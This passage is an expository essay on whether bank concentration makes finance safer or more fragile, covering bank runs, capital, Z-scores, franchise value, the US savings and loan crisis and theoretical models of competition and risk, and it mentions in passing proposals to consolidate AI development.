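# Does Bank Concentration Make Finance Safer or More Fragile? The Debate and Its Bearing on Consolidated AI Development

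## How banks fail, and how concentration and stability are measured

Bank concentration is the share of a country's banking that its largest banks hold. Economists have argued since the 1980s over whether a system with a few large banks is safer than one with many banks competing for customers. Regulators face the question whenever two large banks ask to merge. A similar question has arisen more recently in AI, where some proposals would merge the work of the leading developers into one or a few joint projects.

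On the *concentration–stability* view, a few large banks make crises less likely. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2007), in *Bank Concentration and Fragility*, give the usual reasons. Banks that face little competition earn higher profits, which absorb losses and give the owners something to lose if the bank fails (its franchise value). Large banks can spread their lending more widely, and a handful of banks may be easier to supervise than hundreds. On the *concentration–fragility* view, a few large banks make crises more likely. Banks with market power charge firms more for loans, which leads those firms to take bigger risks. Large banks may also be too complex to supervise well, and may expect the government to rescue them because they are too big to fail. Gabrieli, Marionnet and Sammeth, in the Banque de France's bulletin, add that the disorderly collapse of one large, interconnected group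 can bring down others.

Many authors frame the dispute in terms of competition instead. "Competition–fragility" is the claim that competition makes banks riskier, and it usually names the same side as "concentration–stability", on the assumption that fewer banks compete less. "Competition–stability" pairs with "concentration–fragility" in the same way. Vives (2010) distinguishes two ways competition could do harm, by making depositors more likely to panic and by giving banks more reason to gamble. Both camps may be partly right. Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss (2017), in *Bank competition and financial stability*, point out that a bank with market power might have riskier borrowers and still be safer if it holds more capital to protect its future profits.

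### Runs and deposit insurance

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years. Economists call this maturity transformation. The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) describes a conflict between savers, who want some of their money within reach, and borrowers such as home buyers, who must know that the lender will not suddenly demand repayment. A bank can satisfy both because only some depositors need cash at any one time. It cannot pay all of them at once because it can turn its loans into cash quickly only at a loss.

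*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced the standard model of bank runs, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrated it with a numerical example. A hundred people each deposit $1. The bank invests the $100 in projects that pay $2 per dollar after two periods but return only the original dollar if the bank ends them after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one period and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank ends $32 worth of projects to pay them. The other $68 doubles to $136, which gives the remaining 75 their $1.81 each. A cautious saver prefers this deal to investing alone, which would return $1 if they needed the money early and $2 if they could wait.

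But the patient depositors may come to expect that others will withdraw. Paying 79 people $1.28 each would take $101.12, more than the bank has, so anyone still waiting would get nothing. Even before that point, once a depositor expects more than about 56 of the 100 to withdraw, taking $1.28 now is better than waiting. If everyone expects a run, everyone is therefore right to join it, and the bank fails although its projects were sound. News can start a run if depositors see it and know the others have seen it. Even a newspaper story that many of them know to be false would be enough, because they may still expect the rest to act on it.

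A bank can stop the run by refusing further withdrawals after the twenty-fifth. This works if the bank knows how many people really need cash. If the number varies, the bank will sometimes shut out people who need their money. Deposit insurance avoids this problem. Because the government promises to pay depositors whatever happens to the bank, the patient ones have no reason to hurry, and in the model the government never has to pay. A private insurer would have to hold large reserves to make the same promise believable, whereas a government can raise taxes.

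The projects in this model carry no risk, so the bank cannot gamble with insured money. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledged in their conclusion that if managers could choose how much risk to take, partly out of sight, insurance would create moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. They expected insurance to require some form of regulation. They also noted that if banks expect a central bank to rescue them only when many fail together, each bank has a reason to take the same interest-rate risk as the rest.

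### Thin capital and limited liability

A bank's capital, or equity, is what would be left for its owners if it paid all its debts. Most banks have little capital compared with their loans. The owners also have limited liability, so if the bank fails, they lose only their stake. Together, low capital and limited liability can make a bad gamble attractive to the owners.

Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, funded by $92 of interest-free deposits and $8 of the owners' money, which is its capital. Safe loans will be worth $101 at the end of the year. Risky loans will be worth either $112 or $86, with equal chances, so they are the worse investment, averaging $99. But the safe loans leave the owners with $9, while the risky ones leave them with either $20 or nothing, an average of $10, so the owners gain by choosing the risky loans. If those loans go badly, the bank is $6 short, and the depositors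 or their insurer bear that loss. If the owners had put in $20 and the depositors $80, the safe loans would leave the owners with $21 and the risky ones with either $32 or $6, an average of $19, so the owners would choose the safe loans. This is the main argument for minimum capital requirements.

Uninsured depositors who noticed the gamble would ask for a higher interest rate or take their money elsewhere. Insured depositors have little reason to watch for it. Insurance therefore removes one check on risk-taking, but Beck and colleagues observe that limited liability and heavy borrowing are enough to create the temptation to gamble even without deposit insurance.

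### One failure or many

When a single small bank fails, other banks can usually take over its customers. A systemic crisis, in which much of a country's banking system is in distress at once, does far more damage. In the United States, the number of banks halved in three years during the Great Depression. The Nobel Prize account explains why recovery is slow. A bank knows its borrowers, how they used their loans and what it takes to get the money back. When the bank fails, this knowledge is lost, and other lenders need years to rebuild it. The surviving banks fear runs of their own and move their money out of loans and into assets they can sell quickly.

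Researchers who want to count such crises need a rule. The one that Beck and colleagues adopted in 2007, from earlier work by Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, treats banking distress as systemic if it meets any of four conditions:

- the authorities took emergency measures, such as freezing deposits or guaranteeing all of them
- the government nationalised banks on a large scale
- bad loans reached at least 10 percent of the banking system's assets
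- the rescue cost at least 2 percent of GDP

Three of the four conditions depend on what a government did, so a country whose government steps in early may count as having had a crisis, while another with similar losses and a more passive government may not. The authors warn that systemic crises are hard to define and date.

### Measuring the safety of a bank

Crises are rare, so many researchers measure the safety of individual banks instead, most often with the Z-score. (Corporate finance has an unrelated Z-score, devised by Edward Altman to predict bankruptcy.) The World Bank's *Financial stability*, a reference entry, gives the formula:

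Z = (return on assets + equity/assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

The standard deviation measures how much the bank's return varies from year to year. A bank with an average return of 1 percent, equity of 8 percent of its assets and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point has a Z-score of 9. Its return would have to fall by nine standard deviations, from 1 percent to minus 8 percent, to wipe out its equity. A higher score means a safer bank. A score of 9 is unremarkable, since the 1,679 values in the World Bank's *BANK Z-SCORE* data file range from 0.4 to 91, with a mean of 11.4.

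Turning the score into a probability is harder. Lepetit and Strobel (2015), in *Bank insolvency risk and Z-score measures*, prove that the chance of insolvency is at most 1/(1 + Z²), whatever the distribution of returns. For a score of 9, that is 1/82, or about 1.2 percent. Mercadier and Strobel (2024), in *Bank insolvency risk, Z-score measures and unimodal returns*, reduce this limit to four-ninths of its value, about 0.5 percent, by assuming that returns cluster around a single peak. If returns followed the normal bell curve, the chance would be far below one in a billion, but real banks' returns fit that curve poorly. Because these figures differ so widely, the Z-score is better for ranking banks than for predicting how often one will fail.

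The score also depends on the bank's accounts. A bank that smooths its reported profits lowers their standard deviation and so raises its score without becoming safer. Researchers often calculate the deviation over only three or five years, so a risky bank can look sound if those years were calm.

A Z-score covers only one bank at a time, which is its most serious gap for the dispute over concentration. Suppose two countries have ten banks each, and every bank has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. In the first country, the banks lend to unrelated businesses and fail independently. In the second, all ten hold the same kind of property loans, and they survive or fail together. The Z-scores could be identical. Both countries would lose one bank every ten years on average, but the first would nearly always lose one at a time, while the second would lose its whole banking system about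 once a century. Economists call the second country's problem common exposure. The Z-score also omits contagion, in which one bank's failure causes losses at others. Averaging the scores of all the banks in a country captures neither problem, and *Bank insolvency risk and aggregate Z-score measures* (Strobel, 2010) shows that the usual averages are also biased.

Some newer measures consider how a firm would fare in a crisis across the financial system. SRISK, for example, estimates how much more capital a financial firm would need to meet a target of 8 percent of its assets if the stock market fell by more than 40 percent in six months. The calculation requires share prices, and many banks are not publicly traded.

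### Measuring concentration and competition

The simplest measure of concentration is the three-bank share, the percentage of all bank assets that the three largest banks hold. Some researchers use the five largest. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) includes every bank. It is the sum of the squares of their percentage shares, and it ranges from nearly 0 for a system of many small banks to 10,000 for a monopoly. Banking systems with the same three-bank share can have quite different HHIs. If four banks hold 25 percent each, the three-bank share is 75 percent and the HHI is 2,500. If one bank holds 65 percent and seven others hold 5 percent each, the three-bank share is still 75 percent, but the HHI is 4,400 because squaring gives the dominant bank more weight.

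Competition is how hard banks must work to win customers. Researchers have to infer it from prices, costs and profits. The World Bank's *Banking competition* describes three common measures.

The **Lerner index** is the difference between a bank's price and its marginal cost (the cost of adding one more unit of output), divided by the price. A higher value means less competition. A bank that earns 6 cents per dollar of assets at a marginal cost of 4.5 cents has an index of 0.25.

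The **H-statistic** is the percentage change in banks' revenue when the prices of all their inputs, such as deposits and staff, rise by 1 percent. It equals 1 under perfect competition, where revenue rises by the same percentage as costs. It is zero or negative under monopoly, where the bank responds to higher costs by cutting output and its revenue does not rise.

The **Boone indicator** is the percentage change in profit associated with a 1 percent higher marginal cost. It is normally negative, and a more negative value means more competition, because inefficient banks then lose more of their profit to efficient ones.

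Some of these measures rise with competition and others fall, which makes results easy to misread. In *Another Look at “Bank Competition and Financial Stability”*, Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019) explain that a negative link between the H-statistic and crises would favour the competition–stability view, as would a positive link between the Lerner index and bad loans.

Combining the Lerner index with the Z-score, as many studies do, creates a further problem because profit raises both. Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013) warn in *Bank competition and stability* that a link between market power and safety could then result partly from how the two measures are calculated. One check is whether market power also goes with steadier profits, since the standard deviation of returns does not include the level of profit.

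### Why concentration is a poor guide to competition

Competition depends partly on contestability, the ease with which new firms can enter a market, which the three-bank share does not measure. Suppose one country has three banks, and any foreign bank may freely open a branch there. Another has five hundred banks, but the law confines each to its own town, where it is the only lender. The three-bank share is 100 percent in the first country and close to zero in the second. Yet the three banks in the first must keep their loan rates low enough to discourage newcomers, while borrowers in the second have nowhere else to go. Contestability also depends on easy exit, since a bank is more willing to enter a market it can leave without heavy losses.

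Fierce competition can also reduce the number of banks and raise concentration, as when an efficient bank wins customers from its rivals and then buys the weaker ones. A merger between banks in two distant cities raises the national three-bank share without reducing any local borrower's choice of banks.

Treating "concentration–stability" and "competition–fragility" as one position can mislead, because a country's banking system can be both concentrated and competitive. If such systems had few crises, that would support the concentration–stability view and count against the claim that competition makes banks fragile.

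## Protected banks and franchise value, 1933 to 1990

For much of the twentieth century, the United States had thousands of small banks, and laws shielded most of them from competition. Bank failures rose sharply in the 1980s, after those laws had weakened, and some economists concluded that the protection had kept banks safe.

### The limits and how they eroded

In 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, Congress passed an act that created federal deposit insurance and restricted competition among banks. Many lawmakers believed that banks had bid too high for deposits in the 1920s and then made risky loans to cover the interest. The act banned interest on checking accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap the rates on savings deposits, under a rule called Regulation Q. Regulators also considered whether a town needed another bank before they let one open.

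Limits on branching were older, and small-town bankers defended them as a barrier against big-city rivals. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) reports that before 1970 about two-thirds of the states restricted branching within their borders. A 1956 federal law stopped bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from buying a bank in another state unless that state expressly allowed it, and no state did.

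New technology and new rivals weakened these barriers before most legislatures acted. Cash machines let a bank serve a town without building a branch there. In the late 1970s money market funds, which invest in short-term debt, began to offer a close substitute for bank deposits, with no ceiling on the return. The government phased out the Regulation Q ceilings by the mid-1980s. States also loosened their limits on bank expansion. Jayaratne and Strahan's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* counts only fourteen states that permitted statewide branching in 1975, and none that admitted holding companies from other states. By 1990, by the same count, all but three permitted statewide branching and all but Hawaii admitted out-of-state holding companies.

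Banks now had to pay more for their deposits. *Cost and Technical Change* (1990), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, finds that interest costs rose faster in the 1980s than banks could cut their operating expenses.

Bank failures rose sharply in the 1980s. According to the Congressional Budget Office, an average of 8 banks a year closed or needed assistance in the 1970s, at a yearly cost to the insurance fund of $11 million. From 1980 to 1985 the average was 52 banks and $1.1 billion, and in 1989 the total was 207 banks and $6 billion. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, did far worse. They specialised in home mortgages and had their own federal insurer, which was insolvent by about $90 billion by early 1989, according to a Treasury estimate in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The Thrift Insurance Crisis* (1989).

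Moral hazard alone could not explain the timing. Since the 1930s the insurers had charged safe and risky banks the same premium rate, so owners could gamble at the insurers' expense, but for about fifty years few seem to have done so.

### Why a valuable bank might not gamble

Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, pointed out that the usual account of deposit insurance left something out. A bank's owners lose more than their capital when it fails. They also lose the charter, and with it all the profit the bank would have earned in later years. A bank gambles only if

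gain from the gamble now > added probability of failure × franchise value

Suppose a gamble would bring the owners an extra 4 on average but raise the probability of failure by 10 percentage points. If the franchise is worth 60, the expected loss is 6, and the owners decline. They accept if the franchise is worth less than 40. At 30, for example, the expected loss is only 3.

Competition matters because it determines how much profit a bank has to lose. A bank that earns 6 a year above all its costs, including the cost of capital, has a franchise worth 60 if investors discount future profits at 10 percent. If new rivals cut that profit to 3, the franchise falls to 30. The gamble is now profitable, even though the bank's managers, borrowers and insurance haven't changed.

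In the earlier example of a bank with $8 of capital and $92 of deposits, the owners gained $1 on average by choosing risky loans, which raised the chance of failure from zero to one half. By the same reasoning, a franchise worth more than $2 would have led them to choose safe loans. It would have discouraged risk as extra capital does, without anyone having to put in more money.

Marcus's own model is more general. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, set it out as follows. On the day an examiner inspects the bank, its assets are worth A, its debts B and its charter C. The owners' stake is then worth

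- A − B + C, if A is at least as large as B
- nothing, if A is smaller than B

Riskier assets raise the average value of A − B to the owners, because the insurer bears the losses when A − B falls below zero. But they also make the owners of a solvent bank less likely to keep its charter value, C. Which effect is larger depends on C and on how much capital the bank has. A bank with plenty of capital is unlikely to fail whatever its charter is worth, so differences in charter value should have little effect on how much risk it takes.

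The formula also implies that a valuable charter can encourage risk at banks already in trouble. If a bank with assets of 90 and debts of 100 plays safe, it will fail the next inspection and its owners will certainly lose the charter. Only a gamble can save it, and the more valuable the charter, the more the owners stand to gain from trying. Franchise value therefore discourages risk only while a bank is solvent or close to it. Marcus concluded that the fear of losing a charter could make banks extremely cautious, but that extreme risk-taking was also possible.

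### Keeley's test

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this argument to explain why the trouble began in the 1980s. He argued that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters, so banks had less to lose and chose riskier assets and less capital. His 1988 working paper of the same title tested the idea on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

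Franchise value can't be observed directly, so Keeley estimated it using a ratio called q, the market value of a bank's assets divided by their value in its accounts. The market value is the total price of the bank's shares plus its debts. If a bank's assets are worth $500 million in its accounts and $520 million at market value, q is 1.04, and the extra 4 percent is the estimated franchise value. Keeley tied the decline in q to looser state branching laws, which had exposed banks to new competitors.

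Keeley measured a bank's risk by its ratio of capital to assets at market values and by the interest rate it paid on large certificates of deposit. These certificates exceed the insurance limit, so their holders demand a higher rate from a bank they think might fail. Banks with a higher q had more capital and paid lower rates, as the hypothesis predicts. Demsetz and colleagues add that Keeley traced the fall in franchise value back through the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, well before the failures began.

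The result for capital is less convincing than the result for rates on certificates of deposit, because the share price is used to calculate both q and the capital ratio, but not those rates. If a bank has book assets of 100, debts of 94 and shares worth 6, its q is 1.00 and its capital ratio is 6 percent. If the shares rise to 10, q becomes 1.04 and the capital ratio 9.6 percent, although the bank has done nothing to make itself safer.

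q may also fall for reasons other than competition. When interest rates rise, old fixed-rate loans lose value but stay on the books at their original value. The bank's market value drops, and q drops with it, even if the bank has no more rivals than before. Interest rates rose steeply in the 1970s, just as the barriers to competition began to weaken.

In the years that mattered most, bank capital also rose when the theory would predict a fall. Furlong (1988), in *Changes in Bank Risk-Taking*, found that the average capital ratio of 98 large holding companies rose from under 5 percent in 1980 to about 6.5 percent in 1986, and rose even more at market values. Regulators had introduced their first numerical minimums in December 1981, which may have outweighed the effect of weaker franchises. The banks could still have taken more risk in their lending, but regulation seems to have affected their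 capital more than franchise value did in those years.

### Later tests on banks

Demsetz and colleagues repeated the exercise for 1986 to 1994 with more than 100 holding companies, which together held a little under half of US banking assets. They used Keeley's q but a broader measure of risk, the variability of each company's weekly stock returns over a year. They measured q at the start of each year, so risk taken during the year could not have caused it. Across 938 yearly observations, an increase in franchise value equal to 1 percent of assets was associated with about 3.6 percent less risk. The figure was 2.9 percent when they compared each company only with itself in other years.

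The safer companies held more capital and spread their lending more evenly across types of loan, but they did not lend less or avoid business loans. In *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) later tested franchise value together with conflicts between owners and managers, and found that franchise value still mattered.

These results support the second half of Keeley's argument, that banks with more to lose take less risk. They are weaker evidence for the first half, that protection from competition is what gives banks more to lose. A bank's franchise may be valuable because the law keeps rivals out, but also because the bank is better run or knows its borrowers better. Demsetz and colleagues thought that by the 1990s efficiency and lending relationships had become important sources of franchise value, while protection had faded. A bank that gets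 its franchise value from efficiency or lending relationships can be safe in a competitive market.

Other studies were less favourable. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, lists two from the 1990s in which the link depended on the years chosen, and another in which well-capitalised banks did not behave as the theory predicts. Gan also criticises the measures. Falling share prices lower q and tend to make stock returns more variable, so q and variability can move in opposite directions even if no bank changes its behaviour. Another flaw would tend to hide the effect, because share prices include the value of the government's guarantee. That guarantee is worth most to risky banks, so a risky bank's q may overstate its franchise value.

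Furlong and Kwan's re-examination, prepared for a workshop of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, covered 626 publicly traded bank holding companies over a longer period, from 1986 to 2003. They measured franchise value as the market price of a bank's equity divided by its book value. Over the whole period, banks with higher franchise value held more capital, had fewer overdue loans, and had share prices that fluctuated less for reasons specific to the bank.

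But when Furlong and Kwan estimated the relationship separately for each quarter, they found that most of the effect came from the years before about 1995. After that it weakened or disappeared on most measures, especially for the largest banks, even though charters had become much more valuable. They attribute the change mainly to capital, which rose strongly in the early 1990s, and partly to stricter supervision and closer monitoring by investors. Marcus's formula implies the same weakening for well-capitalised banks. The finding limits how far Keeley's result applies, because franchise value seems to restrain banks mainly when capital is low and supervision is weak.

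They also found that operating efficiency, rather than protection, was the most consistent source of charter value for banks of every size and in nearly every period. The ten largest holding companies had increased their share of the industry's assets from 35 percent in 1992 to 61 percent in 2004. National concentration and charter values were both far higher than in the late 1980s, yet a valuable charter no longer made much difference to how much risk a bank took.

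### The savings and loan crisis

Keeley's critics could also point out that competition was only one of several things that went wrong in the 1980s. This is clearest among the thrifts, and Keeley himself supplied some of the evidence. His 1989 account of the crisis, written with Jonathan Neuberger and published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, begins with interest rates. Thrifts had made fixed-rate loans lasting decades, using deposits that savers could soon withdraw. When rates soared between late 1979 and 1981, many thrifts had to pay more for deposits than they earned on mortgages. At market values, much of the industry was insolvent in 1981, although its accounts did not show it.

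The insurer could not afford to close all the insolvent thrifts, so regulators let them stay open and hoped that rates would fall. Congress meanwhile allowed thrifts into new lines of business that examiners did not know well. Neuberger and Keeley say that stiffer competition in mortgage lending also made matters worse. Many owners, with no money of their own left at stake, used insured deposits to buy high-risk bonds and commercial property. By the end of 1988 the insurer had dealt with more than 200 insolvent thrifts at a cost of about $40 billion, and most estimates of the remaining bill were far higher than the industry could pay.

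The thrifts' first losses came from falling asset values, before most of the gambling. In 1991 the Cato Institute went further and blamed the old regulations for steering thrifts into long fixed-rate mortgages and keeping them from spreading their lending across regions. On this view, the protected system exposed thrifts to the same risk, and they were safe only as long as interest rates stayed low. The same criticism applies in part to banks. A bank that can't expand outside its state earns more from local customers, but it can't diversify against a local slump. The American rules gave banks the protected profits that the concentration–stability view values, but denied them the diversification that it also counts as an advantage of large banks.

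Gan tried to isolate the effect of competition by studying thrifts in Texas, where most lending was local and the number of rivals varied from town to town. The sample had 259 thrifts in 1984, 187 of them urban. Thrifts with fewer competitors were more profitable. For urban thrifts, Gan's estimate implies that the return on assets was about 0.7 percentage points lower in a town with two thrifts than in a town with one, a large difference when the average return was only 0.22 percent. But competition explained only a small part of the variation in profits.

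In 1986 oil prices collapsed and a new tax law made property a less attractive investment. Texas real estate crashed, and the thrifts' profits vanished. Office buildings in the region lost about 30 percent of their value between 1985 and 1987. Gan expected owners whose thrifts had good prospects to protect those prospects by being cautious, and the rest to gamble on recovery.

The figures broadly fit the franchise value argument. Between 1984 and 1987, Texas thrifts raised their direct investments in property from 0.96 to 2.28 percent of assets, on average. These percentages understate the risk, because thrifts often invested a token amount in a development and then lent much more to it. Their brokered deposits, which usually paid high interest rates, grew from 3.96 to 7.68 percent of assets. Thrifts elsewhere changed little on either measure. The gap between cautious and risky thrifts in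 Texas also widened, and urban thrifts with low franchise value were more likely to add risk, though the evidence was weaker for brokered deposits than for property.

This design deals with part of the objection. The same oil shock hit all the urban thrifts, and the same lax supervisors oversaw them (most Texas thrifts had no examination between 1983 and 1985), so neither can easily explain why thrifts with fewer rivals behaved more cautiously. But outside the crash years, Gan found no statistically significant relationship between franchise value and the level of risk. Franchise value was also a poor predictor of which thrifts failed, perhaps because regulators kept some of the worst gamblers open.

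Gan's study therefore helps explain which thrifts gambled once the crisis had begun. It cannot show how much of the national loss competition caused, and the insolvencies of 1981 suggest that much of the damage would have occurred anyway. The study also measures concentration locally. Of the thrifts that were alone in their town, 58 percent had assets below $100 million, while in towns with four or more thrifts, 39 percent had assets above $500 million. The evidence suggests that lenders sheltered from competition gambled less, but in Texas those lenders were seldom large.

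Protecting banks from competition also had drawbacks. Gan notes that banks with market power can charge borrowers more, pay savers less and let their own costs rise. Congress responded to the crisis without restoring the old limits. A 1989 law strengthened capital standards for thrifts and gave regulators more power to close failing ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1989) objected that the new standards still relied on book values, which had hidden the insolvencies of 1981. In 1991 Congress required regulators to intervene earlier in weak banks and told the deposit insurer to charge risky banks more. In 1994 it opened the way to nationwide banking.

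## Opposing models of competition and bank risk, 1994 to 2010

Marcus and Keeley took the value of a bank's charter as given and asked how it affected the bank's appetite for risk. In the 1990s economists began building models in which competition determines both charter value and risk appetite. The early models mostly supported the competition–fragility view. In 2005 two economists reversed the result by changing one assumption, so that a bank's borrowers, not the bank, decide how risky its loans are. A model published in 2010 combined the two effects and found that more competition could make banks safer up to a point and riskier after that.

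### A sudden switch from safe to risky

Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, studied a single bank with a local monopoly on deposits. Each year the bank chooses how many deposits to take, how much capital to hold and how risky its assets will be. If its debts exceed its assets at the end of the year, regulators close it and the owners lose the charter. The value of an open bank, v, is then

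v = expected profit this year + δ × probability of survival × v

where δ is the value today of a dollar due next year. The same v appears on both sides because a bank that survives the year faces the same choice again.

Suppose δ is 0.9. A safe bank earns 4 a year and never fails, so v = 4 + 0.9v, which gives a value of 40. A risky bank earns 6 a year but has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, so v = 6 + 0.81v, or about 32. The owners choose the safe policy. Now suppose competition cuts yearly profit by 1.5 under either policy. The safe bank is worth 25 and the risky one about 24, so the owners still choose safety. If competition cuts profit by 2 instead, the safe bank is worth 20 and the risky one about 21. The owners switch to the risky policy, and the yearly chance of failure rises from zero to 10 percent.

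The bank in Suarez's model never takes moderate risk. Because its owners have limited liability, once gambling is profitable at all, they take as much risk and hold as little capital as the rules allow. Competition can therefore erode profits for years without visibly changing the bank's behavior, until one more small change makes it switch to maximum risk. Suarez thought this might explain why American banks got into trouble so abruptly in the 1980s. If a country's banks differed in market power, they would switch at different times, and the change would look more gradual.

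Competition is not the only thing that can cause the switch. Looser limits on capital or on risky assets also make gambling more attractive, as do higher interest rates, because they reduce the present value of future profits. The switch may not show up as a fall in the bank's share price. If regulators loosen the limits on risky assets, a bank may start to gamble and become more valuable to its owners at the same time. This is another reason to be careful with Keeley's q, which rests on the assumption that a high market value is a sign that a bank has a lot to lose.

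Suarez found that the threat of closure does not restrain a bank if its owners are allowed to wait until it has failed and then keep the charter by putting in new money. The threat also has no effect under perfect competition, because the charter is then worth nothing.

### Deposit rates and the no-gambling condition

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, modelled this choice in a market where banks compete for deposits by offering higher interest rates. They asked whether the financial liberalisation of the previous two decades had helped cause the banking crises that followed, and whether higher capital requirements could undo the damage.

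In their model, too, the bank chooses the risk. For every dollar of deposits it adds k dollars of capital and invests the total, 1 + k. A prudent investment returns a per dollar. A gamble returns more than that, g, with probability θ, and otherwise so little that the bank fails. The gamble is the worse investment on average. Depositors receive r per dollar, including the dollar itself, and the government insures them. Capital costs the bank c per dollar, which is more than the prudent investment returns. The bank's yearly profit per dollar of deposits is then

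- if it is prudent, P = a(1 + k) − ck − r
- if it gambles, G = θ[g(1 + k) − r] − ck

A prudent bank earns P every year, which is worth P/(1 − δ) today. A gambling bank survives each year only with probability θ, so its profits are worth G/(1 − θδ). The bank stays prudent if

P/(1 − δ) ≥ G/(1 − θδ)

Multiply both sides by 1 − θδ, which equals (1 − δ) + δ(1 − θ). The left side becomes P + δ(1 − θ)P/(1 − δ). Moving P to the other side gives the no-gambling condition:

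G − P ≤ (1 − θ) × δ × P/(1 − δ)

The left side is the extra profit from gambling this year. The right side is the probability that the gamble fails, multiplied by the present value of the franchise the bank would lose. In the example above, the extra profit was 2, the probability of failure 0.1 and δ 0.9, so the franchise had to be worth at least 22.2. A safe bank's franchise is worth that much when the bank earns 2.22 a year, which is the profit at which the bank in the example switches.

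This is the comparison that Marcus described, but the value of the franchise now depends on what banks pay for deposits. Substituting P and G into the condition and solving for r gives the highest deposit rate at which banks stay prudent:

r = (1 − δ)(a − θg)(1 + k)/(1 − θ) + δ[a(1 + k) − ck]

Suppose a prudent investment returns 1.08 and a gamble returns 1.15 nine times in ten, with δ again at 0.9. A bank with no capital stays prudent only if it pays depositors 1.017 or less, an interest rate of 1.7 percent. Competition can easily push the rate higher. If a bank's deposits grow by e percent whenever it raises its total repayment by 1 percent, a prudent bank will offer 1.08 × e/(e + 1). When e is 50, this is an interest rate of 5.9 percent, far above the limit. In a market that competitive, there is no equilibrium in which all the banks are prudent.

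Capital requirements are the usual remedy, but they have two opposing effects. They put more of the owners' own money at stake, which discourages gambling. But capital is expensive, so they also reduce yearly profits and the value of the franchise, which encourages gambling. In the example, suppose regulators demand 8 cents of capital per dollar of deposits. If capital costs 12 percent a year, the highest safe deposit rate rises only from 1.70 to 1.77 percent. If it costs 14 percent, the rate falls to 1.63 percent, so the requirement makes gambling more tempting. The first effect would be stronger if the gamble were a much worse investment on average, or if the owners were more short-sighted.

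Hellmann and colleagues found a second weakness in relying on capital alone. At a deposit rate of 1.7 percent, the bank in the example is indifferent between prudence and gambling once it counts future profits. In the current year alone, a prudent bank earns 6.3 cents per dollar of deposits, while a gambling bank expects 12 cents. A bank that plans to gamble therefore gains more from each extra dollar of deposits, and it will raise its deposit rate to take customers from its rivals. To make this unprofitable, regulators must require more capital than would keep a bank prudent with the deposits it already has.

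A ceiling on deposit rates blocks the plan directly. Hellmann and colleagues proved that for any policy using capital requirements alone, some combination of a ceiling and a lower capital requirement gives depositors the same return and banks higher profits. The proof assumes that the cost of capital and the return on loans are fixed. When they let both vary, they could no longer rule out that borrowers would be worse off.

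Hellmann and colleagues preferred a ceiling on deposit rates set somewhat above the market rate and tied to the yield on government debt. Prudent banks would never reach it, but it would stop a gambling bank from growing fast. They did not recommend a return to Regulation Q. Its ceiling was fixed, and after the oil shock of 1973 it was lower than inflation, so savers took their money elsewhere. Banks that could not compete on interest gave away toasters and opened branches instead, which used up some of the profit the ceiling was meant to protect.

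Reducing the number of banks is a poorer substitute in this model. Limits on entry raise the value of a franchise, but the remaining banks can still outbid each other for deposits. The argument supports restraining competition for deposits more than it supports concentration.

### When the bank chooses the risk

*Competition and Financial Stability* (Allen and Gale, 2003) sets out a model, first published in a book in 2000, in which the number of banks directly affects how much risk they take. A regulator charters n banks, and each decides how many deposits to take and how risky an investment to make with them. Investments with a higher possible return are less likely to succeed, and one that fails pays nothing. The more deposits the banks take in total, the higher the interest rate they must all pay. The government insures the deposits, so savers ignore the risk.

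The simplest version uses straight lines. An investment that returns s if it succeeds does so with probability 1 − s, and the deposit rate equals total deposits, D. All the quantities are on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 1, so only the direction of the result matters. A bank with deposits d earns its margin, s − D, on each unit of deposits if the investment succeeds, and nothing otherwise. Its expected profit is

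(1 − s)(s − D)d

The bank makes two choices:

1. **Risk.** A slightly higher s adds to the bank's return when it succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − s. It also makes success less likely, which costs the bank its margin, s − D. The best choice balances the two, so 1 − s = s − D.
2. **Deposits.** One more unit of deposits earns the margin, s − D. It also raises the interest rate on all the bank's deposits, which costs d. The best choice is where s − D = d.

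The success probability, the margin and the deposits of each bank are therefore all equal. Call this common value m. Then s = 1 − m, and total deposits are D = nm. Putting both into s − D = m gives

1 − m − nm = m

so m = 1/(n + 2). The investment succeeds with probability 1/3 if there is one bank, 1/4 if there are two, and 1/12 if there are ten. As the number of banks grows, the probability falls towards zero.

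As its margin shrinks, a bank keeps less of the return when it succeeds and so loses less by failing, which leads it to seek a higher return. The logic is the same as in the franchise-value argument, except that the model covers a single period, so the bank protects this year's profit instead of future profits. Even the monopolist takes too much risk, since expected return is highest at a safer choice, s = 1/2, which succeeds half the time. Corbae and Levine (2019), in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, derive the same benchmark for a closely related model.

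The result also holds if every bank pays the same premium for deposit insurance regardless of its risk, or if the number of savers grows with the number of banks. In either case, as the number of banks grows, their margins shrink toward zero and they choose increasingly risky investments. Allen and Gale concluded that a regulator seeking the most valuable outcome for society would never allow unlimited entry and might keep the number of banks quite small.

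Allen and Gale did not think this settled the question. The version of *Competition and Financial Stability* they published in 2004 stresses that different models give different answers and that competition sometimes increases stability. Several of their other examples are relevant to the dispute.

Perotti and Suarez modeled two banks competing over many years. If one fails, the other gains a temporary monopoly. That prospect makes both banks more careful, because a bank that gambles and fails leaves the monopoly to its rival.

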